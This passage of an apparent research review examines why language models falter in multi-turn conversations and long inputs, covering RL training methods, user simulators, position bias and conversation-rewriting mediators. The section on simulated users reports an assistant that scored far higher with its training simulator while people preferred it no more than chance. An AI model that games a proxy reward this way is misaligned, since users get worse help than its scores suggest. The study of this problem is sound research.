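GRPO with the ordinary reward achieved about 70% of RLSTA's average gain across the four models in the main comparison, and did slightly better than RLSTA on corrections. The anchor may be more valuable where no program can check the answer, since training on the anchor alone gave results comparable to the full method. The training didn't stop models from using long histories. On summaries of inputs of tens of thousands of tokens spread over several turns, Qwen2.5 7B's score barely changed and Qwen3 4B's rose from 55.5 to 63.2.

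RLSTA largely avoids the credit problem because it trains only the final reply, but for the same reason it never teaches the model to ask a question or to wait.

The same study tested CollabLLM on sharded maths, where it scored 43.3, compared with 44.3 for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B and 65.4 for RLSTA. This result is weak evidence of how useful CollabLLM is to real people, because the user in a sharded conversation eventually supplies every piece, so asking good questions helps the model very little.

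### When the user corrects a mistake

Chen, Zhang and colleagues object that abstention can't help when a user changes something already said. Suppose a user asks for the cost of dinner for eight at £15 each, and the model answers £120. The user then writes, "Sorry, there will be ten of us." The first request was complete, so the model had no reason to abstain. It now has to drop the old total and answer £150.

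The objection holds for the first reply, but a model trained to abstain might still be good at revising later. The researchers compared RLSTA with RLAAR only on requests that arrived in pieces, so they didn't test this. The two methods performed similarly on those requests. On average, RLSTA's multi-turn score was 74.4% of its single-turn score, and RLAAR's was 76.4%.

The nearest test is *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which first used SFT to teach models to wait or ask while information was missing. In the second stage, the model wrote its own replies throughout a sharded conversation, and training moved its final-answer probabilities towards those it gave when all the pieces came in one message. This resembles Zheng and colleagues' method, MAIGO, but trains only the final answer.

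The researchers then had a simulated user state false values and correct them later. Llama 3.1 8B got 69.5% of these conversations right, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without false values. A model that has learned to wait can therefore accept corrections. But a false value could arrive while the request was still incomplete, so the model might not yet have committed to an answer. The second stage of training may also explain the result, since it taught the model to give good final answers after its own earlier replies. Neither study has tested a model trained mainly to abstain on requests that look complete but are wrong, the case the objection describes.

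Corrections seem to do less harm than missing information. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests, performance fell by over 20% on average when information arrived in pieces, but by about 10% when users corrected a complete request. Abstention therefore targets the larger problem, at least in these tests.

### Simulated users and real ones

A model can get better at conversations with its simulated user without becoming more useful to people. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after SFT on the users' side of WildChat conversations. Judge models that were given the user's goal scored each conversation.

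The assistant trained with the role-played user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, up from 68.5 before training. But when 283 people compared assistants side by side on writing tasks, they preferred this one to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator 58.1% of the time.

Making the role-play more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of real user tasks, the assistant trained with the basic role-played user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting conversations from real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding varied personalities raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 68.4% of the time, although it had an advantage because WildBench also comes from WildChat users. A larger model for the role-played user brought no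 significant gain, but a larger WildChat simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%.

These results seem to conflict with the CollabLLM trial, in which a role-played user was good enough to train an assistant that people liked. But CollabLLM used a larger assistant, gave its simulator a target document and scored the result against that document. Its participants also rated one assistant each instead of choosing between two. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

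Role-played users can also make an assistant look better than it is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users but 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three frontier models played the user. Small pretrained models playing the user made the agent look worse, lowering its success rate by about 15 points. The benefit of involving a user also depends on which model plays the user. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), user participation raised success by 11.7 points with GPT-4.1 as the user and by an average of 19.4 points with three other models.

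Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained their own 9-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations, some of which included users' explanations of why they had sent each message. They also trained it to produce 13 awkward behaviours, such as hiding preferences, gradually changing the requirements and not cooperating with requests for clarification. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This is good evidence against overfitting to one simulator, but the nine test users were also simulators.

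*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulators trained by SFT on real chats sound natural but follow their assigned goals very poorly. An assistant trained with such a simulator could lose reward for failing to satisfy a request that the simulator never made. The paper's remedy is to train the simulator with RL, rewarding both natural language and faithfulness to the goal. *TRACER* (2026) also applies RL to the simulator, but compares the simulator's whole conversations with real ones.

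A good simulator can also help assign credit to individual steps. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the simulated user's next reaction to judge the agent's preceding work, so the agent doesn't have to learn only from the final result. In a second method from Phan, Huynh and colleagues, a "coach" model reads the simulator's private thoughts and next message, then writes notes on how the agent could have served the user better. A copy of the agent that can read these notes gives the original agent a training signal for every token. This further improved results with all nine test users.

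### Cost and the limits of sharded training

Simulating conversations takes a lot of compute. CollabLLM simulates three continuations of up to two turns each for every candidate reply, which can require six more user messages and six more replies. Comparing two candidates at every turn of a five-turn conversation can take 60 extra user messages and 60 extra replies. RLAAR needs up to 20 replies per problem but no user model, because a program sends the pieces of the problem. RLSTA reuses stored histories and needs only eight final replies for each.

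Chen, Wu and Leskovec argue that RL's cost and weak credit signal make self-distillation, their second stage, a better choice. Their results are good, but not clearly better than RL's. Four methods report maths scores for Qwen2.5 7B when the problem arrives over several turns:

| Method | What it trains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPO | Single replies | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| RLAAR | Every reply in a conversation | 59.8 | 79.2 |
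| Found in Conversation | Waiting, then the final answer | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| RLSTA | The final reply | 63.8 | 85.7 |

The starting scores differ because the methods were tested in different settings, so the final scores can't be used to rank the methods. But each method gained between 19 and 22 points despite very different rewards, so a developer could reasonably start with the one that costs the least to run.

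Whether training includes bad histories seems to matter. In *Found in Conversation*, SFT alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7 to 55.6. The second stage raised it to 60.0 when the earlier replies were ready-made refusals, and to 71.7 when the model wrote those replies itself. RLSTA worked with stored histories, even ones from a different model, perhaps because its filter was designed to keep the harmful ones.

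Prompting takes even less compute but is unreliable. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to wait until it had every value lowered its score from 44.7 to 31.3, while the same instruction raised Phi-4's from 61.2 to 67.9. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each earlier message by its estimated relevance before the model gives its final answer. This improved all nine combinations of model and task tested, by up to 37.7%. But like the RECAP test, the method depends on knowing which message is last.

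The gains from training may also depend on the format of the test. RLAAR, RLSTA and *Found in Conversation* all trained models on school maths problems cut into pieces, then tested them on other problems cut up the same way. Some of the skill transfers to other tasks. RLAAR raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on database queries from 38.5 to 65.4 without any database training. But RLSTA raised the same model's score on code by less than 4 points, and *Found in Conversation* used 96 to 201 extra examples to adapt each model to database queries.

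Even these transfer tests use the same kind of conversation, in which a cooperative user supplies one fact at a time and the request has one correct answer. The trials with real people cover open-ended writing, which is almost the opposite case. Suh and colleagues' best simulator improved creative writing and editing more than the basic role-played user did, but made no significant difference on maths or code. RLAAR, ICPO and RLSTA improved maths scores, but their studies didn't include real users.

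## Judging whether the data was the cause

Many of these changes to the training data made models better at long inputs or conversations. That doesn't prove that the old data caused the weaknesses, because extra training might help a model overcome a fault in its architecture. Long-input scores can also rise without any change to the data. Olmo Hybrid's RULER score rose by 8 points when its developers removed the position encoding and kept the same training mixture.

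To show that new data improved a model, an experiment must hold fixed the starting model, the number of training tokens and all the other data. Otherwise the gain could come from longer training, or from extra mathematical text added along with the new documents. Showing that the old data caused the weakness requires a further experiment, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on data with and without the suspected flaw and check whether the weakness appears only when the flaw is present.

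### How well the remedies meet this standard

| Comparison | Held fixed | What else changed | How well it isolates the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' key-token weights against equal weights | Model, text, training steps | Computing time | Very well, but it tests the loss and not the text |
| LongForge, broad questions against narrow ones | Model, question writer, number of examples | Little | Well |
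| Chen filter, LongAttn and LADM against random long text | Model, tokens | Subject and style of the documents | Fairly well |
| Gao recipe, one kind of long document against another | Model, tokens, short documents | Subject and style of the documents | Fairly well |
| TurnWise (Graf and colleagues), conversations against one-turn copies | Model, number of examples | Tokens per example | Fairly well |
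| TrajLong, exercises against raw records | Model, tokens, other data | Worked solutions from a stronger model | Partly |
| OctoLong (Paul and colleagues) against the Gao recipe's mixture | Model, tokens, SFT | Much of the remaining mixture | Poorly |
| RLSTA against SFT | Starting model | The whole training method | Poorly |
| Qwen2.5-1M's exercises | No comparison run | – | Not at all |

The better comparisons show that a particular change in training made a difference. But none of them involved training a model from scratch on richer text or more conversations, so they don't show that ordinary data caused the weakness.

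### Moving the evidence in a retriever's training data

A cleaner test comes from the neighbouring field of dense retrieval. A dense retriever turns a query and each document into vectors, then ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Dense retrievers tend to miss documents whose relevant passage comes late. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) examined whether the cause could be the fine-tuning data, in which the relevant passage usually comes early.

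The researchers split Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write questions whose answers appeared in only one third. They kept a question only if three ranking models all picked the intended third by a clear margin. They then built four training sets: one with every answer in the beginning third, one with every answer in the middle, one with every answer at the end, and one with an equal mix of the three. Each set had about 40,900 examples and the same spread of document lengths. The researchers trained eight pretrained models on each set, keeping all other settings the same for a given model.

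All eight models did best where their training evidence had been. Qwen3 0.6B, trained on evidence at the beginning, scored 0.672 out of 1 when the answer came early and 0.407 when it came late. The version trained on evidence at the end scored 0.415 and 0.702. Yu and colleagues summarize the difference as

sensitivity = 1 − (lowest score at any position / highest score at any position)

which gives 1 − 0.407/0.672 ≈ 0.39 for the version trained on early evidence. With the equal mixture it was 0.07.

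The paper reports that balanced data cut sensitivity by 56–87% relative to the worst of the three skewed training sets. On the benchmark that covers all eight models, the cut is still large, at 39–76%, relative to the least sensitive skewed version. Before this training, some models leaned slightly towards the beginning of a document and others towards the end. The new data mostly overrode both tendencies, although traces remained in some models.

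This is strong evidence that training data can create a position bias and that different data can remove it. It is weaker evidence about chat models, which do a different job and are usually much larger than these retrievers (at most 1.1 billion parameters). The study also shows how such a bias can go unnoticed. On three standard retrieval benchmarks, the versions trained on early evidence had the highest average score (0.393, against 0.345 for the balanced versions) because two of the benchmarks mostly put the evidence early.

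### When small language models neglect the middle

Language models often use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch to see which tasks produce it. Each input was a list of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns. In a combined task, it had to do both.

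After training on free recall, GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B repeated nearly everything, usually starting from the beginning of the list. After training on running span, they did best on the most recent items. After training on the combined task, the two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle.

The combined task still required every noun in the middle, just as free recall did, and only added extra practice on the last few. The GPT-2 models therefore neglected the middle despite practicing it, seemingly because the extra practice at the end competed with it. If the same thing happens in pretraining, adding long-range dependencies may not be enough while nearby words still dominate the loss.

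The task can't be the whole cause, though, because Llama 3.2 1B still recalled the combined lists almost perfectly. The only change was that it started from either end of the list. Size may explain some of the difference, but GPT-2 Large isn't much smaller, at about 0.8 billion parameters, and the two models also differ in design. When the models had to fill in a missing stretch of a sequence, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, the GPT-2 models again had a clear dip in the middle, and Llama had a much smaller one.

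Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, strongly favoured the beginning of the list. T5, which has an encoder that reads in both directions, had no such preference. Both models were trained on the same task, so the task alone does not explain the bias.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, varied the data and the architecture separately. Their small networks saw eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. Networks with a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, favoured early items even when the match was equally likely to be anywhere, so this bias came from the architecture. Adding layers strengthened it. Accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data always put the match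 first or last and the network also had a position encoding.

### The case for architecture

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the pattern is present before any training. A new model has random weights, so each token spreads its attention about evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The first token can affect the last one directly, and also through every token in between. With more layers, the number of these indirect routes grows fastest for the earliest tokens. In a long input, the influence of a token at position x (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end) after H layers is

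influence = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With four layers, the formula gives an influence of about 16.3 for a token 1% of the way through the input and 0.056 for one halfway through, a ratio of nearly 300. By the formula alone, the end of the input would have the least influence. But transformers also have residual connections, which pass each token's own vector on to the next layer and so give the last token a direct route to the output.

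Chowdhury tested this on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, measuring how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions would affect the final output. The ranking of positions matched the prediction with a correlation of 0.99, and removing the position encoding made almost no difference. In the pretrained version of the model, positions in the middle also had less influence than those near either end. Its highest influence was about 1,000 times its lowest, compared with about 100 times before training.

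Chowdhury concludes that standard pretraining doesn't overcome the architecture. However, the valley became about ten times deeper during training, and because the experiment didn't vary the text, it doesn't show whether the architecture or the text was responsible. Chowdhury also acknowledges that a deep valley doesn't necessarily mean poor recall. Llama 3.2 1B has the same kind of mask and residual connections, yet it recalled the 64-item lists almost perfectly.

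Other theoretical work is more cautious. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) finds that neither causal masking nor residual connections alone force a dip in the middle, and that training changes which positions have influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) closely predicted each position's influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. But according to Chowdhury, its predictions used measurements from pretrained models, so they may already reflect the training data.

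Most plausibly, architecture gives a model an initial bias toward certain positions in the input, and the training data affects how much that bias hurts recall. To confirm this for chat models, researchers would have to do for a large language model what Yu and colleagues did for retrievers. Even then, the result would concern position within the input, which isn't quite the same as the distance between passages. A model could treat the beginning, middle and end equally and still be poor at combining passages that are far apart.

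### Whether users leave out too much

For conversations, the main rival explanation concerns the user. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that an early guess is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive answers. A model that can't tell what this user wants does best, on average, by answering as if for a typical user. They divide the chance of a given reply into two parts:

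P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

where the sum covers everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to do a task once it knows what the task is. The second is its ability to work out the task from the conversation. If users leave out details, the argument goes, the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify the intent, and neither a larger model nor better training can supply what is missing.

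In the packing-list example, 60% of the users who mentioned Georgia meant the US state, so no amount of training could make a single guess right more often than that.

But this can't explain the loss in sharded conversations, because the user has supplied every piece by the last turn. Laban and Hayashi designed the test to guarantee this, and models kept about 95% of their score when they received the same pieces in one message. Liu and colleagues themselves write that the model "usually has access to the raw information" in these conversations. Training methods such as RLSTA have also raised sharded scores without giving the model more information about the task.

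In the RECAP test, the earlier conversation still lowered GPT-4o's score after the user had restated every requirement. This contradicts the formula's assumption that the rest of the conversation no longer affects the reply once the intent is clear.

Liu and colleagues also cite Laban and Hayashi's results as showing a constant loss of about 60% across models of very different sizes. That figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept. In Laban and Hayashi's table, the entry for GPT-4o is 57.9, which is the average across six tasks of its SHARDED score divided by its FULL score. The entries for all fifteen models average 61, which matches the reported loss of 39%. The mistake is easy to make because the table's caption describes the column as showing drops. The corrected losses are still fairly similar, from 34% to about 50%, but this isn't specific evidence of missing information,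 since models with similar training data could have similar losses for that reason alone.

Two parts of the argument still hold. The first, that training for helpfulness leads to early guesses, is plausible, but it supports the data explanation because it concerns what post-training rewards. The second is that outside the test, a user may never supply the missing detail. Someone who wanted a list for the country of Georgia might get one for the US state, assume the assistant is bad at travel advice, and leave. Laban and Hayashi similarly suggest that their test probably understates the losses in real conversations. Training can still help by teaching the model to ask. If the user doesn't answer, the model needs another source for the missing detail, such as an earlier conversation about flights to Tbilisi.

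### Gains without retraining

Liu and colleagues' own remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers this request. Another model writes a short set of rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples per task. Under one rule, the mediator collects the facts and figures the user has given and ignores the assistant's replies.

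These are the average scores on code, database queries, function calls and maths:

| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's FULL average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered between 57% and 62% of the gap for each model. Some of this gain may come from learning the benchmark's format, since the rules were based on its single-message requests. Even so, the gain counts against the paper's main argument. The mediator saw only the conversation and a few general rules, so much of the information about what the user wanted must already have been in the conversation.

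Reminding the model of earlier facts helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the average only to 54.7, and Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5. Turning the facts into a clear request seems to matter more than giving the model access to them.

In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) rewrite the conversation only when the model seems to be getting confused. After each reply, their system averages the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, the measure of uncertainty used in EntropyLong, over the reply's tokens. If the average has risen since the previous reply by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages as one request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request without seeing the old conversation, and the dialogue continues from there. For example, with a threshold of 0.3,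 a rise in average entropy from 0.5 to 0.9 when the user mentions the melting snowballs would trigger a reset.

Over five tasks, GPT-4o averaged 51.4 without resets and 75.6 with them, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 44.3 and 71.8. With all the pieces in one message, the two models scored 79.2 and 73.8. But Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from Laban and Hayashi instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the two experiments could have affected the result.

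Resets alone are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. GPT-4o had about one reset for every 51 pieces of information, and a typical question has about six pieces, so only about 12% of questions would have had a reset. Even if every reset turned a failure into a success, the score would rise by about 12 points, half of the reported 24-point gain. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives at most about 21 of the 27.5 points gained. These limits are rough because the reset rates are averages over different tasks.

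Llama 3.1 8B had a reset about once per question, so resets could have had a much larger effect on it. But its results are also hard to interpret, because it scored 52.0 on code with resets and only 21.2 when it received all the pieces in one message. Several attempts would help, but they probably wouldn't more than double the score.

A smaller experiment compared ways of timing the resets for Llama. On function calls, its score rose by 12.5 points when entropy triggered the resets, 8.5 when they came after every five pieces, and 4.5 when they came at random. On database queries, entropy-triggered resets added 40 points and regular ones 26, but entropy triggered more than twice as many resets. With only 50 questions per task, these results are modest evidence that the timing matters.

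Neither method changes the model's weights, so any real gain shows that the model could already do more of the tasks. ERGO is especially informative because the same model that loses track of the conversation also writes the combined request. It can put the pieces together when told to, but often doesn't do so unprompted. That makes a fixed architectural limit less likely and fits with post-training having given the model too little practice.

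A mediator's success doesn't prove that a lack of practice is the cause, for the same reason that a successful data remedy doesn't. Rewriting the request removes the model's earlier replies, so it would also help a model whose architecture made it rely too heavily on them. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and the same number of tokens, one with complete requests and the other with requests that arrive in pieces. If a lack of practice is the cause, the second copy's performance should drop much less in new sharded conversations, and adding a mediator should help it little.
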